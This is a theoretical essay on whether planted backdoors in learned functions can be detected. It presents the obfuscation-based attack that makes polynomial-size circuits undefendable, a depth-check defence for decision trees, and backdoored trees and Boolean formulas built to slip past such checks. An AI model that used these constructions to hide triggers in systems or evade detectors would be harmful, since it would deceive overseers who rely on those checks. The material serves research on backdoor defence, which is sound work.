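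The table needs $2^{2n}$ bits, one for each combination of key and input. Each function still has a description of only $n$ bits, but no fast program can evaluate it. If such functions are allowed, a class containing a single function with random outputs is a much simpler example. The attacker has no other function to switch to, so a defender that always accepts wins every game. No fast learner can succeed, because it must output a hypothesis that is fast to evaluate, and no such hypothesis comes close to a random table. The lookup-table result is therefore correct, but we learn little from it about how defending relates to learning. The question is interesting only when the functions in the class are fast to compute.

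Christiano and colleagues conjecture (Conjecture 5.4) that if one-way functions exist, then some class of polynomial-time computable functions is efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable. The obvious candidate replaces the oracle with a pseudorandom function.

That would settle the learning half, because pseudorandom functions are hard to learn. Servedio explains that they remain hard even if the inputs are uniform and the learner can query the function at inputs of its choice. The functions can also be fairly simple. If certain products of two primes are hard to factor, circuits with only five layers of majority gates (which output their more common input value) can compute pseudorandom functions.

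Defending the class is the harder part, because pseudorandomness only gives a guarantee for a random key and against tests that run in polynomial time. In the detection game, the attacker can choose the worst key and the worst distribution, and has unlimited time to search for $f^*$. Two keys could produce nearly identical functions without any fast test detecting it.

Adding one exception at a secret random input, as in the special-cased class, is enough to give a pseudorandom function this defect. The function remains pseudorandom because a fast test has almost no chance of finding the exception. But under the uniform distribution, the attacker has a valid $f^*$ for every trigger. The defender can read the exception from the key in this example, but near-copies are not guaranteed to be this easy to spot in general. Anyone proving the conjecture must therefore choose or construct the pseudorandom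 function carefully. Christiano and colleagues expected that this "might not be too challenging".

The repaired count gives some support for their optimism, because it works with far less than full randomness. It involves only $N(N+1)$ output bits at a time, or about $9n^2$ for $N = 3n$. Some fast hash functions with short public seeds have outputs that behave as independent coin flips in groups of that size. One could apply such a hash to the key and input together, and flip the pseudorandom function's output whenever the hash is 1. For nearly every seed, the same count would then rule out the diagonal pattern, and always accepting would be a good defence.

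The missing step is to show that the combined function is still hard to learn, since the hash also depends on the secret key and might conceivably leak information about it. The combined function wouldn't have to be fully pseudorandom. As Kaneko points out in his work on poisoning, a function can be distinguishable from a random one and still resist every attempt to reconstruct it with reasonable accuracy.

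As of early December 2026, the conjecture appears to be open. A proof along these lines would produce another artificial class. Christiano and colleagues consider finding a natural one a central challenge, and they suggest circuits of logarithmic depth as a candidate.

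## Why can no fast defender protect general circuits?

The special-cased random functions were easy to defend because each description listed its one exception. A circuit can contain the same kind of exception without explicitly listing it. Christiano and colleagues prove in Theorem 5.5 that the class of polynomial-size Boolean circuits is not efficiently defendable if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) both exist.

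Efficient defendability requires protection only when ε is below some inverse polynomial, so ruling it out requires an attack that works at very small ε. This attack works at $\varepsilon = 2^{-n}$ with uniform inputs, where the attacker can change the output on only one input. Even then, no polynomial-time defender can guarantee a winning probability of $\frac12 + \frac{1}{p(n)}$ for any polynomial $p$.

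A defender could try to detect the trigger by working out what the function should output on that input, or by looking for a part of the circuit that treats the input specially. The attacker uses a pseudorandom function to make the correct output unpredictable, and obfuscation to hide the special treatment.

### A pseudorandom function with one value missing

A *one-way function* is easy to compute but hard to invert. If someone picks a random input and reveals only the output, any polynomial-time algorithm has a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. Multiplying two large random primes is a standard candidate, because nobody knows a fast way to factor the product on an ordinary computer. A one-way function may still have some inputs that are easy to recover, and its output may reveal half of the input's bits.

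Cryptographers can turn any one-way function into a pseudorandom function, whose values no fast test can distinguish from coin flips without the key. But the defender reads the whole circuit, and a circuit that computes a pseudorandom function in the ordinary way contains the key. With the key, the defender can compute the correct output at every input.

The attacker therefore uses a *puncturable* pseudorandom function. From a key $K$ and an input $x^*$, the attacker can make a punctured key that computes the function correctly at every input except $x^*$. A fast test that has $x^*$ and the punctured key, but not $K$, cannot distinguish the missing value from a fresh random bit.

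Several groups of cryptographers noticed around 2013 that a construction from the 1980s already allows this. It uses a pseudorandom generator, which stretches $n$ random bits into $2n$ bits that look random. The key is placed at the root of a binary tree of depth $n$. At each node above the leaves, the generator stretches the node's string, and the left half of the result goes to the left child and the right half to the right child. An input describes a path from the root to a leaf (0 for left, 1 for right), and the function's value is the first bit of the leaf's string.

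With $n = 3$, puncturing the key at 101 means keeping only the strings at nodes 0, 11 and 100. The string at 0 is enough to compute the values at the four inputs that start with 0. The string at 11 gives the values at 110 and 111, and the string at 100 gives the value at that input. Only the value at 101 is missing. In general, a punctured key consists of $n$ strings of $n$ bits each.

However, anyone who sees a punctured key can tell which input's value is missing. In this example, the positions of the three strings show that the input is 101. A punctured key is also easy to distinguish from an ordinary one because it is $n$ times as long.

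### What obfuscation guarantees

An *indistinguishability obfuscator* is a fast randomised algorithm that rewrites a circuit as another circuit with the same behaviour. If two circuits have the same size and agree on every input, no polynomial-time test can distinguish their obfuscated versions, even when given both original circuits. For example, "bit 1 and (bit 2 or bit 3)" always gives the same answer as "(bit 1 and bit 2) or (bit 1 and bit 3)". If we pad the shorter circuit with useless gates to match the longer one, then obfuscate one of the two, nobody can quickly tell which formula we started from.

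The definition guarantees nothing about circuits that differ on even one input. It also doesn't guarantee that any particular secret stays hidden, since obfuscation can't hide a secret that every equivalent circuit reveals. A stronger guarantee would be that an obfuscated program reveals nothing beyond what one could learn by running it, but Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that this is impossible in general. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Obfuscation*, summarises the reason: anyone who has a program's code can feed that code to the program itself, which someone with only query access cannot do.

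iO is not enough on its own to defeat a defender. If P equalled NP, a fast algorithm could replace any circuit with the alphabetically first circuit of the same size and behaviour. Equivalent circuits would then have identical obfuscations, so iO would exist, but one-way functions would not. This is why the theorem assumes both.

### The attack

The attacker chooses the uniform distribution and a random key $K$. Let $C_K$ be a circuit that computes the puncturable pseudorandom function with this key and outputs one bit. The original function is the obfuscated circuit

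$$f = i\mathcal{O}(C_K).$$

Chance then draws the trigger $x^*$. The attacker punctures $K$ at $x^*$, computes the correct output there, and flips it:

$$f^* = i\mathcal{O}\left(x \mapsto \begin{cases} C_{\text{Punc}(K, x^*)}(x) & \text{if } x \neq x^* \\ 1 - C_K(x^*) & \text{if } x = x^* \end{cases}\right).$$

Before obfuscation, this circuit contains the punctured key, the trigger and the flipped bit, but not $K$. It disagrees with $f$ only at $x^*$, so it is valid at $\varepsilon = 2^{-n}$. Every step takes polynomial time, so the attacker needs none of the unlimited computing power that the game allows it. (The game requires a particular $f$ and not a random one, but as with the parity functions, a defender does at least as badly against the worst key as it does on average.)

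### Why the defender cannot tell the difference

The defender must distinguish $(f, x)$ from $(f^*, x^*)$. To show that no fast defender can, the proof adds an intermediate circuit $\tilde f$, built exactly like $f^*$ except that it stores the correct bit, $C_K(x^*)$, for $x^*$. As a result, $\tilde f$ agrees with $f$ everywhere. The proof then moves from $(f, x)$ to $(f^*, x^*)$ in three changes, none of which a fast test can detect.

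| What the defender sees | Inside the obfuscated circuit | Why a fast test can't tell it from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| $(f, x)$ | full key | |
| $(f, x^*)$ | full key | the trigger is random and independent of $f$ |
| $(\tilde f, x^*)$ | punctured key, correct bit at $x^*$ | obfuscation |
| $(f^*, x^*)$ | punctured key, flipped bit at $x^*$ | puncturing |

Replacing $x$ with $x^*$ changes nothing at all, because both are uniform draws made after the attacker has fixed $f$.

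Replacing $f$ with $\tilde f$ is safe by the guarantee of iO, which applies because the circuits inside them behave identically and the attacker pads $C_K$ to make them the same size. The defender also has $x^*$, which was used to build one of the circuits, but the formal definition of iO allows the test to have such side information.

Replacing $\tilde f$ with $f^*$ flips the stored bit. If a fast test could detect the flip, someone holding $x^*$ and the punctured key could use it to tell the missing value from a random bit, by storing the bit in question in the circuit, obfuscating the result, and running the test on it. That would contradict the guarantee of puncturing. The argument requires the obfuscator to be fast, but not to hide anything.

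For example, suppose a fast defender accepts 90% of ordinary inputs and 80% of triggers, so that it wins 55% of games. If it would accept $(\tilde f, x^*)$ 88% of the time, it distinguishes obfuscations of two equivalent circuits with a gap of two percentage points. Its acceptance rate would also depend on the stored bit. The rate is 88% if the bit is correct but 84% if the bit is random, because a random bit is wrong half the time and the defender then accepts only 80% of the time. Neither gap could persist as $n$ grows, because iO and puncturing allow only negligible gaps.

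The example oracle is no help either. Inputs are uniform, so the defender could draw them itself and label them by running the circuit.

### Why the original function must be obfuscated too

If the attacker left $f^*$ unobfuscated, the defender could read the trigger off the circuit. Obfuscating only $f^*$ would also fail, because the defender could reject every obfuscated circuit and accept the rest. This strategy is possible because iO makes two obfuscated circuits look alike without making either look like an ordinary circuit.

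So the attacker has to start from an original function $f$ that is already unreadable and whose outputs look like noise, which the game permits because the attacker chooses $f$. The theorem rules out a fast defence that works for *all* polynomial-size circuits, but it doesn't show that someone could hide a backdoor in every circuit. If $f$ were a simple loan classifier that a fast algorithm could relearn from examples, the defender could predict the right answer at the trigger, however well the attacker had obfuscated the code.

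### The same circuits with unlimited time

A class with $R$-bit descriptions has VC dimension at most $R$, so a defender with unlimited time who uses voting loses at most a fraction

$$15R \cdot 2^{-n}$$

of games against an attacker limited to $\varepsilon = 2^{-n}$. Since $R$ is polynomial in $n$, this shrinks exponentially. With $n = 100$ and descriptions of a trillion bits, it is less than one game in $10^{16}$. A polynomial-time defender facing the same class and the same limit on the attacker wins barely more than half of its games when $n$ is large.

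The fast defender does little better than guessing, while the other defender wins almost always. Shrinking $\varepsilon$ closes this gap only in the trivial case where the attacker can't change anything, which happens with uniform inputs when $\varepsilon$ is below $2^{-n}$. For conjunctions, by contrast, the fast defence worked once $\varepsilon$ was small enough.

The fast defender has enough information to defend against this attack. It could in principle go through all $2^n$ keys, find the one whose function best matches the given circuit, and compare the two outputs at the suspicious input, but that search takes exponential time.

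*Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints* (Bubeck et al., 2019) and *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg et al., 2020) had already described similar gaps for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier.

### How safe are the assumptions?

If P equalled NP, polynomial-size circuits would be efficiently learnable and therefore efficiently defendable. A proof of Theorem 5.5 without assumptions would thus also prove that P is different from NP, which is still an open problem. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a post on the Computational Complexity blog (3 December 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

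Even a proof that P differs from NP might not show that one-way functions exist. NP problems could be hard only on rare inputs, whereas a one-way function has to be hard to invert on random ones. No one has proved that one-way functions exist, and the belief that they do rests on candidates that have survived years of attacks. Secure cryptography would be impossible without one-way functions, as Quanta Magazine explains.

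iO has a shorter and rougher history. Researchers proposed the first plausible general construction in 2013, and attackers broke many of the early candidates. The turning point was *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2021), in which Jain, Lin and Sahai built iO from problems that cryptographers had already studied for other reasons. Its security depends on four of them:

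- *learning with errors* (LWE), which means solving linear equations whose right-hand sides all contain small errors,
- a variant in which most of the equations are exact and a few are completely wrong,
- a problem about elliptic-curve groups with a *pairing*, an operation that allows one multiplication of hidden numbers,
- telling random bits from the output of a very simple pseudorandom generator, in which each output bit depends on only a constant number of input bits.

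A year later they removed LWE from the list.

For some constant $c > 0$, these problems must resist attacks that run in time $2^{n^c}$, not just polynomial-time attacks. This matters for judging AI's recent progress in complexity theory and cryptography, because several of the new algorithms are "subexponential" but much slower than that.

#### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of $n$ yes/no variables satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. It held that every algorithm for this problem needs time $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c > 0$. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm handles conditions on any fixed number of variables. With $m$ conditions it takes time

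$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\; 2^{O\left(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}.$$

This is still close to exponential. With a million variables and logarithms to base 2, the factor $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ is about 0.97, so the exponent hardly changes even if the hidden constant is 1. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the SAT solvers people use in practice.

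Fortnow also stresses that the algorithm doesn't speed up NP problems in general. Translating a problem such as the travelling salesman into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the gain disappears. A 3-SAT algorithm would have to finish within $2^{n^{o(1)}}$ steps to bring every NP problem down to subexponential time this way, and the new one is far slower. Statements that researchers had derived from ETH may still be true for other reasons.

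His post doesn't discuss one-way functions or iO, but the running time answers most of the question. Theorem 5.5 only needs both to withstand polynomial-time tests, and the new algorithm takes far longer than polynomial time. The construction of Jain, Lin and Sahai is more vulnerable, because inverting their simple generator is the kind of problem that the algorithm solves. Each output bit gives a condition on a constant number of the $n$ input bits, so for large enough $n$ the algorithm recovers the input faster than trying all $2^n$ possibilities. However, it still takes more than $2^{n^{0.99}}$ steps, and the construction only requires security against $2^{n^c}$ steps for some $c$, which can be small.

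*Cryptography from Lossy Reductions* had given conditions under which ETH would imply that one-way functions exist. The refutation of ETH removes this possible argument for them, but it is not evidence that they don't exist.

#### Lattices and elliptic curves

LWE belongs to lattice cryptography, which also came under attack in November 2026. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) applies the methods behind the ETH result to versions of LWE with extra algebraic structure. ChatGPT wrote the derivation under the direction of Smart, a cryptographer. The attacks depend on stated conditions, and the document doesn't present them as practical.

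Anthropic then published a quantum algorithm that solves some structured lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, roughly $n^{\log n}$. Aaronson's *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) concludes that the structured problems Ring-LWE and Module-LWE no longer count as hard for quantum computers, while generic LWE apparently still does. A group of cryptographers reached a similar view in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). They report that Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream unstructured systems, and that some of its other results strengthen the case for those systems.

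This barely affects the 2021 construction of iO, because it uses unstructured LWE. The construction was never secure against quantum computers, since a large one could break the elliptic-curve groups it also uses.

Those groups face new classical attacks as well. In *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か* ("Has ECDSA really been broken?"), Kanno examines a preprint from 24 November 2026 with a deterministic subexponential algorithm for discrete logarithms, the type of problem elliptic-curve cryptography relies on. Groups with pairings have had subexponential attacks for decades, so another one doesn't by itself contradict the assumption behind iO. To do that, an attack would have to run in time below $2^{n^c}$ for every $c$.

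Shafi Goldwasser, one of the researchers behind the 2022 work on undetectable backdoors, argues in a Fortune article, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), that the available evidence does not show the foundations of cryptography failing. She has a commercial interest, as a co-founder of an encryption company. She also notes that AI companies have privately disclosed other discoveries that affect some systems in use. But breaking one system isn't enough to undermine Theorem 5.5, which requires only that *some* one-way function and *some* efficient obfuscator exist.

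#### Could anyone run the attack?

Nobody can yet carry out the attack with a provably secure obfuscator. *Obfuscation (Part II)* (Buterin, 2026) reports that the mainstream constructions would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run. Diamond iO, a newer lattice-based design, is far faster but still infeasible, and it relies on assumptions that have been tested much less. *Obfuscation (Part III)* (Buterin, 2026) describes a third approach, local mixing, which repeatedly swaps small pieces of a circuit for equivalent ones. Its security doesn't reduce to any standard hard problem, so confidence in it would have to come from failed attempts to break it, as with hash functions. None of this affects the theorem, because any polynomial running time counts as efficient, however large the polynomial.

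### What if iO turned out to be impossible?

The proof needs iO for the step from $f$ to $\tilde f$. Without it, the correct output at the trigger would still be unpredictable to anyone with only the punctured key, but the defender might be able to tell that the key was punctured.

That wouldn't make circuits defendable. As long as one-way functions exist, no fast algorithm can learn polynomial-size circuits, so the defender couldn't defend by relearning the function, and someone would have to find a different defence. If they did, polynomial-size circuits would be a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable, the kind of class Christiano and colleagues have been looking for.

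The attack also needs only a small part of what iO guarantees. A general obfuscator must work for every pair of equivalent circuits, whereas the attacker only needs to hide whether a pseudorandom function is using its full key or a punctured key with the missing value filled in. An obfuscator that failed on other circuits could still be enough for the attack.

The attack may not even need obfuscation. *Privately Constraining and Programming PRFs, the LWE Way* (Peikert and Shiehian, 2018) uses a fairly strong form of LWE to build a keyed function whose owner can issue keys that add a chosen shift to its outputs. No fast test can determine which shift a key contains, even when given the candidates. An attacker could let $f$ use a key with no shift, and $f^*$ a key that shifts only the output at $x^*$. Rounding errors would make the two functions disagree on a negligible share of other inputs,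 so this attack wouldn't reach $\varepsilon = 2^{-n}$. But a negligible share is eventually below every inverse polynomial, which is enough to rule out efficient defence. If the details work out and this form of LWE is hard, general circuits would be undefendable even without assuming iO.

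## How are decision trees defended in one evaluation, and does the method extend?

Unlike a circuit, whose gates need not reveal an exception, a small decision tree can't hide one, at least when inputs are uniformly random. Christiano and colleagues prove in Theorem 6.1 that, in this setting, a defender can protect trees of polynomial size by following the suspicious input down the tree once and rejecting it if the path is too long. The defender doesn't need to relearn the function or call the example oracle.

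A *decision tree* is a flow chart in which each internal node branches on one input bit. Evaluation starts at the root, goes left if the node's bit is 0 and right if it is 1, and ends at a leaf, which holds the output. The *size* $s$ of a tree is its number of leaves. The *depth* of an input is the number of different bits checked on the way to its leaf.

### Why a backdoor needs a deep leaf

With uniform inputs, each new bit on a path halves the share of inputs that follow it, so a leaf at depth $D$ receives a $2^{-D}$ share of all inputs. The defender finds the depth $D$ of $x'$ in the given tree and rejects if

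$$2^{-D} \leq \frac{\delta}{s}.$$

This rule wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ whenever $\varepsilon < \delta^2/s^2$.

A random input triggers a false alarm with probability at most $\delta$, because each leaf that leads to rejection receives at most a $\delta/s$ share of inputs and the tree has at most $s$ such leaves.

Now suppose the defender sees a trigger. Let $D$ be the depth of $x^*$ in the original tree $f$ and $D^*$ its depth in the backdoored tree $f^*$. Consider the inputs that share a leaf with $x^*$ in both trees. The two functions disagree on all of these inputs, because they disagree at $x^*$ and each is constant on its own leaf. To belong to this group, an input only has to match $x^*$ on the bits that the two paths read, and there are at most $D + D^*$ of those. Therefore

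$$2^{-(D+D^*)} \leq \Pr_x\left[f^*(x) \neq f(x)\right] \leq \varepsilon.$$

So the trigger can't have a shallow leaf in both trees. The attacker fixed $f$ before the trigger was drawn at random, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ the trigger's leaf in $f$ has a share above $\delta/s$. Dividing gives $2^{-D^*} < \varepsilon s/\delta < \delta/s$, and the defender rejects.

For example, take $n = 20$, $s = 16$ and $\delta = 0.1$. The threshold $\delta/s$ is 0.00625, which lies between $2^{-8}$ and $2^{-7}$, so the defender rejects at depth 8 or more. The limit on $\varepsilon$ is about $3.9 \times 10^{-5}$. Let $f$ output the first bit. To plant a backdoor, the attacker builds a tree that compares the input with $x^*$ on bits 1 to 15. As soon as a bit differs, the tree stops and outputs the first bit, as $f$ would. If all 15 bits match, it outputs the opposite of the first bit.

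This $f^*$ has 16 leaves and differs from $f$ on a $2^{-15}$ share of inputs, about $3.1 \times 10^{-5}$, which is within the limit. Stopping one bit earlier would double the share and exceed the limit. The trigger is at depth 15, so the defender rejects. When the coin lands heads, the defender sees a tree that reads one bit and accepts.

The attacker can win only if the trigger lands on a deep leaf of $f$. For example, if $f$ were the 15-bit tree and the trigger reached its last leaf, the attacker could replace $f$ with the one-bit tree, which has no deep leaf for the defender to find. In any tree with 16 leaves, at most 10 in 256 random inputs, or 3.9%, reach depth 8 or beyond. Since $D + D^*$ must be at least 15, $D^*$ can be 7 or less only if $D$ is at least 8. The defender therefore loses at most 3.9% of games, which is below the theorem's bound of 10%.

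The depth has to count distinct bits, because testing the same bit again gives no new information. A tree with 16 leaves can compute $f$ by testing the first bit eight times on every path before outputting a value. A defender who counted nodes would reject every honest input to that tree.

### How much does the shortcut cost?

The depth check takes about as long as evaluating the tree, but it protects against a narrower range of attackers than voting. There are about $2^{104}$ ways to draw a tree with 16 leaves over 20 bits, so the VC dimension of the class is at most 104. The bound for unlimited defenders then guarantees the same 90% for voting when $\varepsilon$ is up to about $6.4 \times 10^{-5}$, only 1.6 times the limit for the depth check.

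The gap widens for larger trees because the depth check's limit on $\varepsilon$ shrinks as $1/s^2$, while the VC dimension grows at most in proportion to $s\log n$. With $s = n = 1000$ and $\delta = 1\%$, the depth check needs $\varepsilon$ below $10^{-10}$, whereas an unlimited defender can tolerate about $5 \times 10^{-8}$.

A defender who knows $\varepsilon$ can choose a different cut-off $\tau$ and reject leaves with a share of at most $\tau$. The same argument then bounds its false-alarm rate by $s\tau$ and its miss rate by $s\varepsilon/\tau$. The best choice is $\tau = \sqrt\varepsilon$, with which the defender loses at most a fraction $s\sqrt\varepsilon$ of games. Changing the cut-off therefore can't remove the square root from the bound this argument gives.

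### What goes wrong when bits are correlated

The proof uses uniformity twice. First, the share of a leaf is $2^{-D}$ only if every bit is a fair coin flip. If the bits are biased but independent, the defender can easily fix this by multiplying the probabilities of the bits on the path instead of counting them.

Second, the proof requires that when two leaves overlap, the probability that an input lands in the overlap is at least the product of the two leaves' probabilities. This holds for independent bits, because the overlap fixes only the bits that the two paths fix. With correlated bits, two common leaves can have a very rare overlap, and an attacker who is allowed to choose the distribution can exploit this.

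Suppose inputs have 101 bits. Half the time, the first bit is 0 and the other hundred are all 1. The rest of the time, the first bit is 1 and exactly five of the others are 1, in random positions. Let $f$ output the first bit.

If the trigger is of the second kind, the attacker uses a tree that outputs 0 if the trigger's five positions are all 1, and 1 otherwise. The tree is correct on inputs of the first kind, which have a 1 in all five positions. It is also correct on every input of the second kind except the trigger, because any other choice of five positions leaves out at least one of the trigger's. There are 75,287,520 ways to choose five positions from a hundred, so $f^*$ differs from $f$ with probability about $6.6 \times 10^{-9}$.

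This tree has six leaves, and the trigger is at depth 5. With $s = 6$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the defender rejects only at depth 6 or deeper, so it accepts the trigger. It loses a quarter of all games, even though $\varepsilon$ is tens of thousands of times smaller than the theorem's limit.

Measuring how many random inputs reach the leaf doesn't help either, because slightly more than half of them reach the same leaf as the trigger. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar checks would work for other functions that are constant on each of a few regions, perhaps even without uniform inputs. This example shows that for correlated inputs, such a check would have to measure more than the region's size.

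### Can anyone learn these trees quickly?

As of early December 2026, no polynomial-time algorithm appears to be known for learning decision trees from uniform random examples. If there were one, Theorem 6.1 would only make an existing defence faster.

The usual method starts from the same fact about deep leaves. Cutting off every path at depth $\log_2(s/\tilde\varepsilon)$ changes a tree's output on at most an $\tilde\varepsilon$ fraction of inputs. The shortened tree is a weighted sum of parities of at most $\log_2(s/\tilde\varepsilon)$ bits each, so a learner can estimate from random examples how strongly each parity correlates with the labels, then add up the parities, weighted by these estimates. But with $n = s = 1000$ and an error of 1%, the learner has to check more than $10^{36}$ parities of up to 17 bits each.

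The running time is $n^{O(\log(s/\tilde\varepsilon))}$, and *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) still gives this bound for a learner that also checks whether its inputs look uniform. For arbitrary distributions, *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (2026) credits Ehrenfeucht and Haussler with a 1989 algorithm that runs in time $n^{O(\log s)}$. Both running times are *quasi-polynomial*, meaning that the exponent grows only logarithmically.

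The difficulty of learning juntas is an obstacle to doing better. A *$k$-junta* is a function that depends on only $k$ of its $n$ input bits, and a tree with $2^k$ leaves can compute any such function by reading all $k$ bits. When $k = \log_2 n$, the tree has only $n$ leaves, so a polynomial-time learner for trees would also learn these juntas in polynomial time.

*The Quantum Learning Menagerie* (2026), a survey, lists two algorithms for learning juntas from ordinary random examples. The first tries all sets of $k$ bits, of which there are about $3 \times 10^{23}$ when $n = 1024$ and $k = 10$. The second takes time roughly $n^{\omega k/(\omega+1)}$, where $\omega$ is the exponent for multiplying matrices. Even if $\omega$ were 2, its smallest possible value, the exponent of $n$ would be $2k/3$.

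*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of results by an internal OpenAI model as of October 7, includes an algorithm showing that the matrix multiplication exponent $\omega$ is at most $9/4$. This lowers the exponent for learning juntas from about $0.70k$ to $0.69k$. None of the titles in the index concerns learning juntas or decision trees.

The difficulty depends on the bits being exactly fair. Consider a junta that outputs 1 when bits 1 and 2 differ. If both bits are fair coin flips, neither one alone is correlated with the output, so a learner has to try pairs. If each bit is 1 with probability 0.6, the output is 1 for 40% of inputs with a 1 in the first position and 60% of those with a 0, so a learner that looks at one bit at a time will detect the correlation. *Low-Degree Learning from Localization Schemes* (2026) cites work from 2009 that turned this idea into an efficient learner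 for decision trees when the bits are independent and their biases are slightly randomised. The learner works for most such distributions but not the uniform one.

*Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* also cites a lower bound from 2023, but that bound applies only to learners that must output a small tree, and a defender can use any hypothesis that predicts well. The bound's proof assumed a randomised form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was refuted in October along with the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

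If juntas are hard to learn, then small decision trees are a natural class that a fast defender can protect but no fast algorithm can learn, provided that inputs are uniform and the learner gets only random examples. This would not fully meet the challenge that Christiano and colleagues set, because their main definitions require success for every distribution.

### A defender can ask its own questions

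The defender has the tree itself, so it can evaluate the tree on any input it chooses instead of relying only on random examples. Learning theorists call each such evaluation a *membership query*. With membership queries, decision trees can be learned in polynomial time under the uniform distribution, using a method that goes back to Goldreich and Levin in 1989.

The method also looks for parities that correlate with the function, but finds the important ones without checking them all. Write the output as $F(x) = 1$ or $-1$ instead of 0 or 1. For a set $S$ of positions, let $\chi_S(x)$ be 1 if $x$ has an even number of 1s in those positions and $-1$ if it has an odd number, and let

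$$c_S = \mathbb{E}_x\left[F(x)\,\chi_S(x)\right].$$

For a tree with $s$ leaves, the absolute values of the correlations $c_S$ add up to at most $s$. The correlations with absolute value below a threshold $\theta$ therefore have squares that add up to at most $\theta s$, and the learner can ignore them if $\theta$ is small compared with $1/s$. At most $1/\theta^2$ correlations are above the threshold, because the squares of all the $c_S$ add up to 1.

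The learner finds them by splitting the sets into those that contain position 1 and those that don't, then splitting each group by position 2, and so on. It drops a group when the sum of its squared correlations is too small. Few groups remain at any stage, so the search takes polynomial time.

The learner can estimate a group's total without listing its members. Suppose the group consists of the sets whose members among the first $k$ positions are exactly $A$. Draw two random strings $y$ and $y'$ of length $k$ and one random string $z$ of length $n-k$. The group's total is

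$$\mathbb{E}\left[F(y,z)\,F(y',z)\,\chi_A(y)\,\chi_A(y')\right],$$

so the learner queries the function at $(y,z)$ and $(y',z)$ and averages over many draws.

Christiano and colleagues say that their proof for ordinary PAC learners carries over to this one, but they don't check the step that could fail. On tails, the defender's queries go to $f^*$, and the vote works only if most runs of the learner avoid the inputs that the attacker has changed. Random examples ensure this automatically, but queries might not. If a learner always queried the all-zeros string, an attacker could change the answer there and corrupt every run.

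The step is valid here because each query is uniformly random on its own, whatever the learner has seen before, even though the two queries in a pair are dependent through their shared $z$. Each query therefore hits a changed input with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and a run with $q$ queries hits at least one with probability at most $q\varepsilon$, however the queries depend on one another. Different runs use fresh randomness, so the voting argument applies as before.

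The resulting defence is efficient in theory but useless at small sizes. In the example with 16 leaves, 20 bits and $\delta = 0.1$, a textbook version makes more than $10^{13}$ queries for a single vote, although there are only about a million inputs. The guarantee then requires $\varepsilon$ below about $2 \times 10^{-14}$, which is so small that the attacker can't change anything. The depth check reads at most 15 bits and tolerates an $\varepsilon$ of $3.9 \times 10^{-5}$.

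A better learner would narrow this gap but couldn't close it. A full tree of depth $\log_2 s$ has $s$ leaves that can be labelled independently, so any learner has to look at a large fraction of them, while the depth check follows one path of $\log_2 s$ steps. Christiano and colleagues conclude that the depth check is faster than any learner for these trees, if we count a call to the example oracle as taking about as long as evaluating a tree.

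### Looking at how the answer came about

The depth check is a *mechanistic* defence because it exploits how the tree computes its output on the given input. It runs the tree only on $x'$, and it would treat two trees that compute the same function differently if one took a longer path to its output. Voting would work just as well without access to the tree's internal structure.

Could a defender do something similar with *Boolean formulas*? These are expressions built from AND, OR and NOT, such as "(bit 1 or bit 2) and bit 3". When a formula is drawn as a circuit, each gate's output goes to at most one other gate.

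The tree defence doesn't extend directly to formulas. An input's path through a tree records every decision, and a small tree has only $s$ possible paths, so most inputs take a common one. The corresponding record for a formula is the list of values at all its gates. But a formula of modest size can compute the parity of all $n$ bits, and every input to it may produce a different list. Each list would then have probability $2^{-n}$, and the defender would reject every input.

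A more cautious defender could look at one gate at a time. A gate with two inputs receives one of four patterns: 00, 01, 10 or 11. The defender would run the formula on $x'$ and reject if some gate received a pattern that it hardly ever receives on random inputs. If part of the backdoor recognises the trigger, one would expect a gate there to behave unusually.

Thomas Read found a counterexample, which Christiano and colleagues include in their discussion. With four bits, and writing $ab$ for "$a$ and $b$" and $\vee$ for "or", it is

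$$f = x_3x_4, \qquad f^* = \big((x_1 \vee x_4x_2)\,x_2 \vee x_4x_3\big)\,x_3.$$

Multiplying out the brackets turns $f^*$ into $x_1x_2x_3 \vee x_3x_4$. This differs from $f$ only when the first three bits are 1 and the fourth is 0, so the trigger is $(1,1,1,0)$. The original function gives 0 there, and the backdoored one gives 1. The six gates of $f^*$ receive these patterns at the trigger:

| Gate | Pattern at the trigger | Share of random inputs with that pattern |
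|---|---|---|
| $x_4$ AND $x_2$ | 0, 1 | 1/4 |
| $x_1$ OR the result | 1, 0 | 3/8 |
| that AND $x_2$ | 1, 1 | 3/8 |
| $x_4$ AND $x_3$ | 0, 1 | 1/4 |
| OR of the last two results | 1, 0 | 1/4 |
| that AND $x_3$ | 1, 1 | 5/16 |

None of these is unusual. In fact, every gate in the formula receives all four patterns on at least one random input in eight.

With four bits, the trigger makes up 1/16 of the inputs, which is not much rarer than 1/8. The same construction works for any $n$, and the figure of 1/8 doesn't change. With $n = 100$, the formula differs from $x_{99}x_{100}$ on only one input out of $2^{100}$, yet every input pattern that occurs at a gate still occurs on at least 1/8 of the inputs.

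The trick is to mix the rare condition with a common one at every stage. After the formula has dealt with bit $k$, its running value is

$$x_1x_2\cdots x_k \;\vee\; x_nx_k.$$

The first part, the long product, is the beginning of the trigger test and is almost never 1 once $k$ is large. The second part, $x_nx_k$, is 1 on a quarter of inputs. So on most inputs where the combined value is 1, it is 1 because of $x_nx_k$, but at the trigger it is 1 because of the long product. A gate further up receives only the combined value, so its output can't depend on which part made that value 1.

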